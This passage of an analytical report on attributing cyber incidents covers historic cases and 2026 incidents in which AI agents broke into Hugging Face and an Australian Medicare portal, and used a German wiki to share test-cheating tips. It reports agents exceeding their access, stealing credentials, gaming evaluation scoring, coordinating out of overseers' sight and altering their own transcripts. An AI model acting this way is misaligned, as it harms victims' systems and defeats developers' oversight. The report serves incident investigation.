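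The Dyn outage differs from the other cases because the government's first public judgment was correct. On 21 October 2016, a flood of traffic overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites, and made Amazon and other popular sites hard to reach. The traffic came from devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over poorly protected equipment such as home cameras. Experts feared that a state-sponsored group was trying to cripple communications before the presidential election, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017). But within five days James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said the culprit was probably not a state, though he cautioned that this was "an early call" (Space Daily).

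One of those responsible for the 2016 attack on Dyn, who was under 18 at the time, pleaded guilty more than four years later. Engadget's *DOJ announces guilty plea for 2016 cyberattack that broke the internet* reports that the target was Sony's PlayStation Network and that Dyn was hit in the process. Mirai's creators, who were different people, had also mostly attacked gaming servers, especially for Minecraft, according to Krebs on Security (2017). Anyone who judged the attacker's ambitions by the damage would have looked for a much more important culprit, but the damage was national because so many companies depended on Dyn.

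### Moonlight Maze

Officials learned from Solar Sunrise to be careful about blaming states, but a state operation was probably under way at the same time. From 1996, intruders took huge amounts of sensitive information from the Pentagon, NASA, the Department of Energy and universities. Like the Cloverdale teenagers, they hid behind computers they had hacked. Kaspersky's *Penquin's Moonlit Maze* recounts how the administrator of one of these computers, in Britain, spent about six months working with the London police and the FBI to record everything the intruders typed.

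In April 1999 the FBI sent a team to Moscow to ask for help identifying the culprits, according to an internal memo (FBI, 1999). That October, Vatis told the Senate publicly that the intrusions appeared to come from Russia. The journalist Rachel Chalmers reported that the trail seemed to lead to the Russian Academy of Sciences and that the attacks took place only during Moscow business hours.

Almost two decades later, Thomas Rid and colleagues found the British server's retired administrator, who still had the working machine under his desk. They and Kaspersky's analysts compared the intruders' tools with those of Turla, the hacking group behind Snake. They found that the techniques were similar and that the intruders' tools could plausibly have developed into Turla's, but they called the case circumstantial and a firm conclusion premature. The evidence linking Turla to the Russian state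 is much stronger, since the U.S. Department of Justice says the government watched FSB officers using Snake from a building in Ryazan.

Russia has been suspected for more than 25 years, but no evidence as conclusive as a confession has emerged. The best evidence that a state was responsible was probably the operation's persistence. Teenagers can break into a military network, but they are less likely to spend three years collecting research from it and to work regular office hours.

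### Planted evidence

Attackers can also mislead investigators deliberately by planting a false flag, which is evidence meant to make an operation look like someone else's work. This evidence can be as simple as a borrowed name.

On 8 April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. They called themselves the Cyber Caliphate, claimed to support Islamic State and posted protests against French military action in Iraq on the station's social media pages. Because of this, the French authorities at first treated the attack as terrorism, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. Two months later, a judicial source told reporters that investigators no longer considered Islamist militants the main lead and were leaning towards Russian hackers (The Moscow Times, 2015).

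Investigators linked the attack on TV5Monde to APT28, a group thought to work for the Kremlin. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for 'Cyber Caliphate' Attack on TV5Monde*, someone had typed the code in Cyrillic during business hours in Moscow and St Petersburg. An attacker could fake both clues, so they were not conclusive. The Social Media Monthly's *TV5 Monde, Russia and the CyberCaliphate* describes two other explanations that Trend Micro considered at the time. APT28 and a separate group of activists might have broken in independently, or APT28 might have passed information to Islamists. Trend Micro thought the second very unlikely because APT28 had been attacking Islamist extremists itself. France did not officially blame Russian military intelligence, the GRU, until April 2025.

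Planting technical evidence takes more work. On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer struck thousands of computers supporting the Games. Within days, researchers had found features in the malware that they associated with groups working for China, Russia and North Korea, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. The features most closely matched those of the Lazarus Group, the North Koreans blamed for the Sony attack.

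The match was in the Rich header, a small block of data that Microsoft's standard programming tools add to the software they build. It contains a hidden list of what went into the program, including the versions of the tools used. Olympic Destroyer's file-erasing component had exactly the same list as an earlier Lazarus program, which ought to mean that the same developers built both.

*The devil's in the Rich header* describes how Kaspersky's analysts compared the program's Rich header, which lists the tools used to build it, with the code itself. The header listed Visual Studio 6, a tool from the 1990s. But the code referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when that tool came out, and its start-up routine was one that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. Someone must have copied the header from the Lazarus program.

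The analysts found another version of the malware, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. If its timestamp is genuine, the attackers built it less than two hours after they hit the Pyeongchang hotels. The header in this version appeared to be authentic, and Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

The false flag fooled some experts for a while. A Kaspersky press release says that the header at first led the company's researchers to conclude tentatively that Lazarus was responsible, and that they looked again because the motive and other findings did not fit. The technical article says instead that the match felt like a false flag from the beginning. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) named no culprit and suggested that the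 mixture of borrowed code might be deliberate. Rascagneres and Lee, of the security company Cisco, argued that analysts should no longer trust attribution based on software alone. In October 2020, prosecutors charged six GRU officers with a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020).

### Why states came under suspicion

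Timing made a state seem a likely culprit in several of these cases. The Solar Sunrise intrusions coincided with the Gulf build-up, the JPMorgan theft with the sanctions and the Dyn outage with an election. Timing is some evidence of a state's involvement, since states do attack during crises, but other attackers do too. The intruders at Rome Laboratory and in Solar Sunrise also chose military systems, which attract both spies and curious teenagers.

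Relay computers abroad misled people because it was easier to see the last country an intrusion had passed through than the one where it began. Emirnet seemed to connect Solar Sunrise to Iraq, though the teenagers responsible were in California. The relays might still have shown that an intruder wanted to hide, but the Moonlight Maze intruders used them too, so investigators could not rely on them to tell a state from a pair of schoolboys.

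The weakest inference was that skilled intruders must have a sponsor. The JPMorgan hackers were good enough to look like state hackers, and Kuji was good enough to look like a professional. In Solar Sunrise, the intruders seemed skilled partly because they used good tools that anybody could download, and partly because the defences were poor. Many administrators had ignored a warning two months earlier.

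An AI agent could mislead investigators in all of these ways. An agent that gets loose during a crisis will look like part of it, even though its developer's testing schedule has nothing to do with diplomacy. Its choice of target can resemble a spy's, and it can pass through hacked servers in other countries as easily as a person can. Skill would be an even worse guide to the culprit than it was in 1998, because one capable model can give the same expertise to a state, a gang or an agent with no orders. Activity at all hours, which made Zane doubt the teenagers, would be normal for an agent.

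Working hours might still help identify people. If an intruder kept to the Moscow working day for months, as in Moonlight Maze, that would be some evidence against an agent running unattended, but it would not rule out one that Russian officers start each morning and stop each evening.

Investigators often corrected the old mistakes because the culprits talked. Pryce gave an informant his telephone number, and some of the evidence against one of Mirai's creators came from people who knew him. An AI agent acting on its own is unlikely to reveal itself to an informant, so investigators would depend more on its developer's records.

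False flags could become more tempting as well. Islamic State was a believable culprit in France in 2015, and since the intrusions of 2026 a runaway AI agent has been one too. A state could leave behind the kind of notes and commands that an AI agent produces, so that the victim blames a runaway agent. Olympic Destroyer suggests one check: comparing the most convenient clue with details that the attacker probably did not think to change.

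### How often investigators are wrong

These cases cannot provide an error rate, because others may have gone unnoticed. If Solar Sunrise, JPMorgan and Dyn count as wrong suspicions of a state and Moonlight Maze as a correct one, the rate is three in four, or 75 per cent. Adding 20 correct suspicions that attracted little attention would lower it to three in 24, or 12.5 per cent. Adding instead six mistakes that never came to light would raise it to nine in ten, or 90 per cent. Even the count of three errors is debatable, because Clapper's early judgment about Dyn was right.

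Famous cases are not a random sample. The story of three teenagers alarming the Pentagon is memorable, and officials had reasons to retell it. Clarke told it in a speech that also mentioned a $250 million request for cyber-defence research, and he gave the two Californians' age as 14 instead of 16. A correct suspicion of a foreign government is less surprising and may stay classified. It is also harder to confirm, because governments usually deny involvement, while teenagers and criminals can end up in court and may plead guilty.

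Calculating an error rate would require a list of every case in which investigators seriously suspected a state early on, together with what they eventually learned. The list would also need the opposite mistakes, such as TV5Monde, where a state passed for a band of militants. The total number of intrusions would not be the right denominator either. Vatis said in October 1999 that the FBI had more than 800 hacking investigations open, and most of them probably never involved suspicion of a foreign state.

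## Faults mistaken for attacks, and attacks mistaken for faults

Investigators can be wrong about whether an attack happened at all, not just about who was behind it. Between 2011 and 2021, incidents at three American utilities set off national alarms about hackers, but the causes were probably a worn-out pump, a visit to Yahoo and a typing mistake. The opposite error, mistaking an attack for a fault, is harder to notice. At an Iranian nuclear plant, saboteurs damaged machines that already broke so often that more breakages would not have seemed strange.

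### Three false alarms

In late 2011 a water pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner Public Water District in Illinois. A repairman checked the control system's logs and found a connection from a Russian internet address under the sign-on of Jim Mimlitz, a contractor. Investigators assumed that somebody had stolen Mimlitz's password (Associated Press, 2011). On 10 November the state's terrorism intelligence centre circulated a report of a "cyber intrusion". The centre meant it as raw early reporting, but a blogger released it to journalists. *Water Supply System Apparently Hacked, with Physical Damage* (2011), a post on a Columbia University website, said the debate over whether hackers could do such a thing "is now over".

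Mimlitz had logged in himself while on a family holiday in Russia that June, after someone from the water district rang and asked him to check some data. Nobody asked him about the login before the report went out. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, then sent people to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect logs. Its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) states that the team and the FBI found no evidence of an intrusion. The login from Russia and the pump failure were both real, but they were five months apart. Even if a thief had logged in that June, investigators would still have needed some sign that this had affected the pump in November.

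Misleading information from the government caused a false alarm at Burlington Electric, a utility in Vermont. On 29 December 2016 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI published a list of indicators for the Russian hackers who had broken into the Democratic Party's servers. Burlington's staff loaded the list into their scanner. The next morning the scanner raised an alert when an employee checked his Yahoo email, because the list included an address belonging to Yahoo, as the utility's manager explained in Threatpost's *What Hack?*. The utility isolated his laptop and told the federal authorities. By eight that evening the Washington Post was reporting that hackers had penetrated the electricity grid, although the laptop was not connected to the grid's controls.

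The alarm lost credibility once officials saw the same traffic elsewhere in the country. At least 30 per cent of the listed addresses were commonly used, including servers run by Amazon and Yahoo, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*. Millions of people use Yahoo's mail servers every day, so connecting to one is almost no evidence of Russian involvement. The government's report had warned that some of the traffic would be legitimate, but a scanner alert does not include that warning. Investigators did find Neutrino, a package that criminals use to deliver malware, on the laptop, but it had no apparent link to the Russian operation. A false alarm about a state may have led them by accident to an ordinary criminal infection.

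The third case is less settled. On 5 February 2021 an employee at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for lye, a chemical that controls acidity, jump from 100 parts per million to 11,000. The employee quickly changed it back. Someone had logged in remotely that morning, which was not unusual. The county sheriff told reporters that a "bad actor" was responsible, and ProPublica reported that the mayor told the city council, "We were breached, there's no question."

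Two years later Al Braithwaite, who had been city manager, said the FBI had spent four months on the case and concluded that the attack "didn't happen". He said investigators assumed that the employee who reported the change had also caused it, according to ABC Action News. The FBI itself said only that it was "not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the incident, and the sheriff's office still had the case open, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*.

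The best evidence for a mistake is the number the employee saw, 11,000. The Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, an industry body, suggested early on that someone might have meant to change 100 to 110 and failed to delete the old zeros, which would have turned 110 into 11,000. Without a record of the keystrokes, that is still only a good guess. By the time the doubts became public, the head of the US cyber security agency had already cited Oldsmar to Congress in support of a $1 billion grant programme. The plant did have weaknesses, such as an outdated version of Windows, so the money might have been justified anyway.

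### Sabotage that looked like wear and tear

Stuxnet is malware that attacked centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, based on interviews with participants, that President Obama secretly ordered an acceleration of the attacks, which had begun under his predecessor.

Iran used an obsolete centrifuge design that it never managed to run reliably. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the plant coped by shutting off each failing machine while the others kept running. Machines that were off appeared on the control screens as grey dots instead of green ones. An official photograph of President Ahmadinejad visiting the control room in 2008 shows two grey dots, which apparently nobody thought worth hiding.

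Stuxnet hid its sabotage by recording normal readings and playing them back to the operators, which Schneier on Security's *More Stuxnet News* compares to the looped security tape in a film about a bank robbery. It also switched off warnings about changes in the centrifuges' speed. One version struck for less than an hour at a time, then waited about 27 days before striking again. Someone watching the screens would therefore have seen a plant running normally, and later a broken machine of a kind that often broke. Ralph Langner's consultancy, the Langner Group, thought that staff at Natanz would have blamed many of the effects on operator error.

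A careful look at the breakages might have raised suspicion. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects the plant, said that up to 10 per cent could fail in a normal year. With 8,692 installed, that would be about 870 a year, or 220 in three months. Losing 1,000 in about three months would be more than four times that rate.

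A high failure rate could still have had an innocent cause, such as a bad batch of parts. Albright and colleagues took this possibility seriously but thought it did not explain why the machines had taken so long to fail. The plant's output of enriched uranium also rose during the same months, which helped hide the damage.

The strongest evidence of sabotage was Stuxnet's code, which contained a motor speed that matched the centrifuge's normal speed almost exactly and instructions to push the motor close to the limit the rotor could withstand. Someone had uploaded an early version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Even with the evidence from the code, Langner accepts that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause, because outsiders don't know how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected. Analysts can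 therefore be confident that there was an attack without knowing which centrifuge failures it caused.

### Havana syndrome

In late 2016, US diplomats in Havana began to report vertigo, extreme headaches and other symptoms of a head injury. More than a thousand American officials around the world have since reported similar episodes, according to WSGW's *Intel review says "very unlikely" foreign adversary behind "Havana Syndrome"*. The government calls these episodes anomalous health incidents. One explanation is that a foreign state, usually thought to be Russia, attacked these people with directed energy, such as pulsed radio waves. The other is that they had various illnesses and injuries that no attacker caused.

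In a review that ended in March 2023, most of the seven participating intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible for the reported anomalous health incidents. Early medical studies had seemed to show a new syndrome or a consistent pattern of brain injury, but the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) said critics had since found weaknesses in their methods. The agencies thought existing conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors had probably caused the incidents.

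By January 2025 the agencies were more clearly split. VOA reported that five of the seven still supported the "very unlikely" judgment and two did not. An official said that analysts could not "rule out" a foreign actor in a small number of cases. An intelligence panel had found in 2022 that pulsed electromagnetic energy could "plausibly" account for some episodes, and the government later spent more than $10 million on a device that produces pulsed radio waves and contains Russian parts. This evidence makes a weapon more believable, but it does not show that one was near any of the victims.

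In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, who was about to step down as director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Her office said in a memo that they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on "absence of evidence", according to Lillis in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'*. The following month the Pentagon renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team and said it had paid nearly $3 million to people affected, according to Cody (2026) in *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth*. The payments do not settle the cause, since officials who doubted Russian involvement had also supported compensation, but the team's new name does seem to favour directed energy as the explanation.

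Withdrawing the assessments left no official conclusion, and the cause was still in dispute in December 2026. *Ten Years After Havana* (Suarez, 2026), a newsletter sympathetic to the victims, reports that a new book by two television producers points to the travels of a Russian military intelligence unit. The dispute may be only about whether a few cases were attacks, since officials have said that other causes explain the vast majority. If ten cases in a thousand were attacks, a study looking for one pattern across all thousand could easily miss them.

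### Why finding no attacker proves little

The memo's complaint about "absence of evidence" is partly reasonable. Finding no trace of an attacker counts against an attack, but only to the extent that the search would have found a trace if there had been an attack.

Suppose investigators initially think an attack and a fault are equally likely. If their search would detect nine attackers out of ten, finding nothing lowers the probability of an attack from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If it would detect only two out of ten, the probability falls only to about 44 per cent. Investigators could truthfully report "no evidence of an intrusion" after either search.

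The search in Illinois was good because the water system was small, the investigators visited it, and the owner of the one suspicious login could explain it. At Natanz, engineers who checked the control screens for tampering would have seen figures the attackers had supplied. The Havana investigators were poorly placed to detect an attack because some patients were tested long after their symptoms began, and nobody had established what trace the supposed weapon would leave.

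Investigators could distinguish faults from attacks more reliably by checking evidence that an intruder would find hard to alter. Control Global's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* argues for monitoring the physical sensors directly, because the people watching the screens mistook replayed data for live readings. The engineers at Natanz might have learned more from a cheap vibration meter with no connection to the plant's network than from another search of their computers.

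### Positive evidence of a fault

Investigators can look for evidence that a fault caused an incident, as they would for any other explanation, instead of accepting a fault as the cause when they run out of suspects.

The most persuasive evidence of a malfunction is usually a failure that engineers can reproduce. If a tax agency's payment system crashes, they can load the same software and data onto an isolated machine. If the copy crashes at the same point, the crash can be explained without an intruder. The evidence is stronger still if the crash stops when they change one suspect setting and returns when they change it back, since that is unlikely to be a coincidence. An attacker could still have triggered the fault on purpose, for instance by sending a record the software cannot handle, so someone should check where that record came from.

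A known defect is weaker evidence, because it shows only what might have gone wrong. Zetter (2011), in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*, says that the Illinois pump simply burned out. But at Natanz, centrifuges were well known to break, which is what made the sabotage so hard to see. The defect should therefore fit the details of the incident, including how many machines failed and when. The Oldsmar typing theory meets this test because it predicts the exact figure on the screen.

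Change records, which show who altered a system, what they altered and when, are often the quickest thing to check. If a rush of security updates did cause the outages of November 2026, the records should show each system failing soon after its updates went in. An outage that began before the updates would need another explanation. A match would not rule out an attack, because an attacker can hide malicious code in an update or time an attack for a busy maintenance weekend.

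### When the faulty system is an AI

The first of these tests is harder to use with AI systems. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. An AI agent's behavior varies even more, because each action affects the information it receives next and the websites it reads may have changed since the incident.

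Failing to reproduce an error is weak evidence that an agent didn't make it. If an agent makes a particular mistake once in a thousand runs, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the mistake won't appear in a hundred reruns. Investigators would need about 3,000 reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. They also need to recreate the original conditions. A model that breaks into infrastructure during a test may rarely do so with ChatGPT's instructions and software, as OpenAI found, so an investigator who reran the task in that setting might wrongly clear the model.

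Reproducing an error in an AI system is weaker evidence of a malfunction than it would be in a payment system, because a backdoor or a prompt injection can also produce the same bad result every time. Investigators who can reproduce an error should therefore remove parts of the input one at a time. If the behaviour depends on one odd phrase in one document, they have reason to ask who wrote it.

An attack is easy to miss when it looks like a known defect. Analysts know that language models make things up, just as staff at Natanz knew that centrifuges broke. An analyst who sees a false statement in an AI-written summary will probably correct it and move on, even if someone planted it. A better test, as at Natanz, is whether errors are more frequent than usual or favour somebody. That test requires a count of the ordinary errors from before anyone was suspicious.

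An agency can save the AI model's version, instructions and settings, along with everything it read, so that investigators can at least repeat the incident under the same conditions. It should keep these records where the agent cannot write to them, because OpenAI has caught models trying to tamper with their own logs.

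## How intrusions in 2026 were traced to AI agents

Developers' records settled most of the known AI cases of 2026. When an agent broke into somebody else's system, its developer could usually look up what it had done, while the victim had only the traces on its own machines. Staff at Hugging Face recognised an AI intruder from those traces within days. In Australia, the agency apparently noticed nothing until the developer wrote to it.

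### Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole operation. The company's log recorded more than 17,000 events, and the intruder had worked through many short-lived computing environments over a single weekend. A human team could hardly have worked that way. Hugging Face used AI to read the log in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

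Hugging Face did not know which model the intruder had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. In Lin's terms, Hugging Face had identified the operator as an AI and assumed that a human sponsor had sent the agents. It had little reason to suspect a developer's runaway test, because there was no known precedent for one.

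Some evidence hinted that the agents came from an AI company. Hugging Face thought the software running them looked like a tool for security research. According to OpenAI, the agents had also copied private files belonging to CyberGym, a cyber security benchmark. A spy would have little use for those files, but they could be valuable to an AI taking a similar test or to the company setting it. However, a criminal could have adapted the same research tool, and a rival developer might have wanted the files. The evidence would have justified contacting AI companies, but not accusing one of them.

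OpenAI contacted Hugging Face first, on 17 July, to ask as a customer whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI's own records identified the intruder, but nobody at the company knew to check them.

On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with its software-package service. Agents in a test were attacking OpenAI's own research computers. This attack was not part of the break-in at Hugging Face, and at first OpenAI saw no link between the two. The discovery was therefore partly luck. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have continued to see itself as a worried customer for much longer.

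While investigating the alert, OpenAI's responders found that agents had been storing files in an account at an outside storage service. They preserved the files and on 20 July found Hugging Face credentials among them. They told Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder it was investigating had stolen them. OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. That caution was reasonable, since two different intruders can steal the same credentials.

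Hugging Face then reported two more matches from its investigation, the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Each match on its own could have had another explanation. The hostname might have appeared because a hacker had taken over OpenAI's server and was using it as a relay, like Karen's computer in Arkansas. It is much less likely that an unrelated attacker held the same credentials, used the same storage account and passed through the same server. OpenAI could also connect the activity to particular test runs, which a relay's owner normally cannot do. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

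Neither company could easily have traced the intrusion alone, because Hugging Face could not see inside OpenAI's tests and OpenAI did not know what Hugging Face's intruder had stolen. If the responders had deleted the files in the storage account before examining them, they might have lost the match that led the companies to talk.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials before the July intrusion. On 13 May, during a training run, an agent looked for a file on the site using a token (a kind of password for software) that someone had left exposed online. On 26 May, other agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected with the intrusion. But anyone who knew about it would have had an obvious reason to check OpenAI's agents when Hugging Face announced a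 break-in by an AI.

OpenAI's responders correctly traced the alert of 27 June to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. But OpenAI gained little from this, because the leaders dealing with the takeover of the same service eight days later did not appreciate that the board existed or why it mattered.

Good logs did not help until somebody asked whether the intruder might be one of the company's own agents. Asking this takes little effort, and an AI company could do so routinely whenever another organisation reports an unexplained intrusion.

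### The motive, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, and from Hugging Face's side they had looked like one attacker.

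Many of these agents had impossible tasks because nobody could exploit the software flaw they were supposed to use. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its secret answers. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

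In its technical report, OpenAI describes the motive more simply, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The difference hardly matters to Hugging Face, which lost the same data either way. But the two accounts differ on the agents' motive even though both rely on OpenAI's records, including the agents' written reasoning.

The researchers had unusual but narrow access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own computers, or how OpenAI had investigated the intrusion. Their report therefore supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but not its account of when the company realised that its agents were responsible.

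OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited the researchers to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

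Critics thought these terms were much too restrictive. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the inquiry to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, objected that groups such as METR depend on OpenAI for access and so have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

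Wildeford's comparison goes too far about the wreckage, since the researchers received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, but it is fairer about time. There was far too much to read, so the researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also altered parts of their own transcripts. The researchers first thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name, and that it usually meant the agent that had assigned hundreds of tasks to the others. If OpenAI had allowed only the two days it originally planned, the researchers might have misunderstood who was organising the work.

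Krueger's objection matters most to the question of whether a person steered the agents, which the inquiry was not designed to answer. There is no sign that anyone did, and it would be odd for OpenAI to accept blame for an outsider's attack. But a government that needed to rule out a spy or a disloyal employee would want its own investigators to check who had access to the test runs and to examine the weeks that OpenAI left out.

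### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach began with a request for research on medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. eastern Australian time on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It failed, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal and got in. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

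An investigator who saw only the two agencies' logs would probably have suspected someone of looking for Australians' medical records. The research task explains both attempts much better, but only OpenAI knew about it. On 25 September, *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?* (Jha, 2026) still described a connection between the two events as unconfirmed.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after searching billions of training and test runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and was not read for almost 36 hours. OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the model reached patients'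 records or set up continuing access.

Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing itself. In Information Age's timeline, drawn from the documents, the agency's staff first appear on 11 September, when they found the email during a daily inbox check. On 14 September they were still testing whether the flaw was real, and an executive was careful to call it "a potential vulnerability". Staff already investigating a break-in would have recognised that the email explained it, or at least checked whether the two matched.

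The agency may not have been watching this site very closely. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had climbed a fence to reach the data, whereas Australia's most sensitive information sits in a fortress. Jha also reports that the site was separate from the systems that handle individual claims and payments. It makes sense to guard statistics less heavily than patients' records, but an agent doing research will often look for statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Since the victim learned of the hack from the developer, there could easily be earlier cases that nobody has reported.

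On 15 September the agency's cyber security team confirmed the flaw and alerted the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after OpenAI sent its email. According to Bot Mutiny, Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

Confirming the flaw showed that someone could have got in as the email described, but not who had done so. A hacker who had found the same flaw could have written to a public inbox in OpenAI's name. Somebody else might also have used the flaw during the twelve weeks before the email. To settle both points, the agency needed to compare OpenAI's records with its own server logs. OpenAI had offered supporting evidence from the start.

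There is now little doubt that OpenAI's models entered Australian government websites without authorisation. OpenAI accepted this and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Companies rarely admit to hacking a government if they can avoid it, so the admission is strong evidence about who was responsible, though not about whether OpenAI has described the breach fully or could have reported it sooner.

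### DseWiki

Outsiders did more of the tracing in the case of DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. OpenAI's agents used it for about two months as a message board to swap tips on cheating in their tests. They did not need to break in, because anyone may edit the site, but they made more than 15,000 edits and tried to continue after moderators began deleting their pages in June.

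The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, concluded that OpenAI was probably responsible. According to Nolan, about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher and OAIResearchMar26. The researchers also found that visitors linked to known OpenAI web addresses had looked at the wiki, and that the agents' activity stopped abruptly afterwards. They inferred that OpenAI employees had discovered the agents and shut them down.

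The account names are very weak evidence on their own. Anybody can register as OpenAIResearcher, and the Russian hackers who attacked TV5Monde called themselves the Cyber Caliphate. The visits are somewhat better evidence, depending on how the researchers identified them. A browser often sends a website the address of the page the visitor came from, but a faker can change that. A visitor's network address is harder to fake because the website sends its reply there, although someone who had hacked an OpenAI computer could still use that computer's address.

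The abrupt stop is some further evidence that the visitors controlled the agents. But someone trying to frame OpenAI could have produced the whole pattern by running the agents, faking a visit and then switching them off. The best reason to doubt this is that they would have had to keep up the deception for two months on a website that hardly anyone read, without knowing whether any researcher would ever find it.

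The researchers might have strengthened their case by checking the messages for details that only OpenAI could know, such as the wording of unpublished test questions. A hoaxer could have made up a misleading username, but would have had to steal those details.

Confirmation came from inside OpenAI. Reuters reported on the wiki in September, quoting unnamed employees who had known about it for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone but confirmed the incident after the article appeared. It did not say when it had first found out. The European Commission had by then received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it had arrived.

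### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real systems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cyber security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

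These cases became public because Anthropic announced them. Someone who found the malicious package first would have had good reason to blame criminals, who regularly plant such packages for programmers to install. The model made no effort to hide, but that might not have helped, because such an intruder may still leave nothing that identifies its developer. Anthropic could distinguish a test that went wrong from an ordinary crime because it could see the models' instructions and the mistake in the set-up.

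A developer's records can also clear its models of suspicion. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the Australian hearing on 6 October that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. The value of that result depends on how likely the review was to find such contact. OpenAI's experience is a reason for caution, because early reports counted four Australian government systems that its model had reached, and the company later notified the government about a sixth site. Anthropic may well be right, but the government would need to know how the company searched to be confident.

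### If the developer had stayed silent

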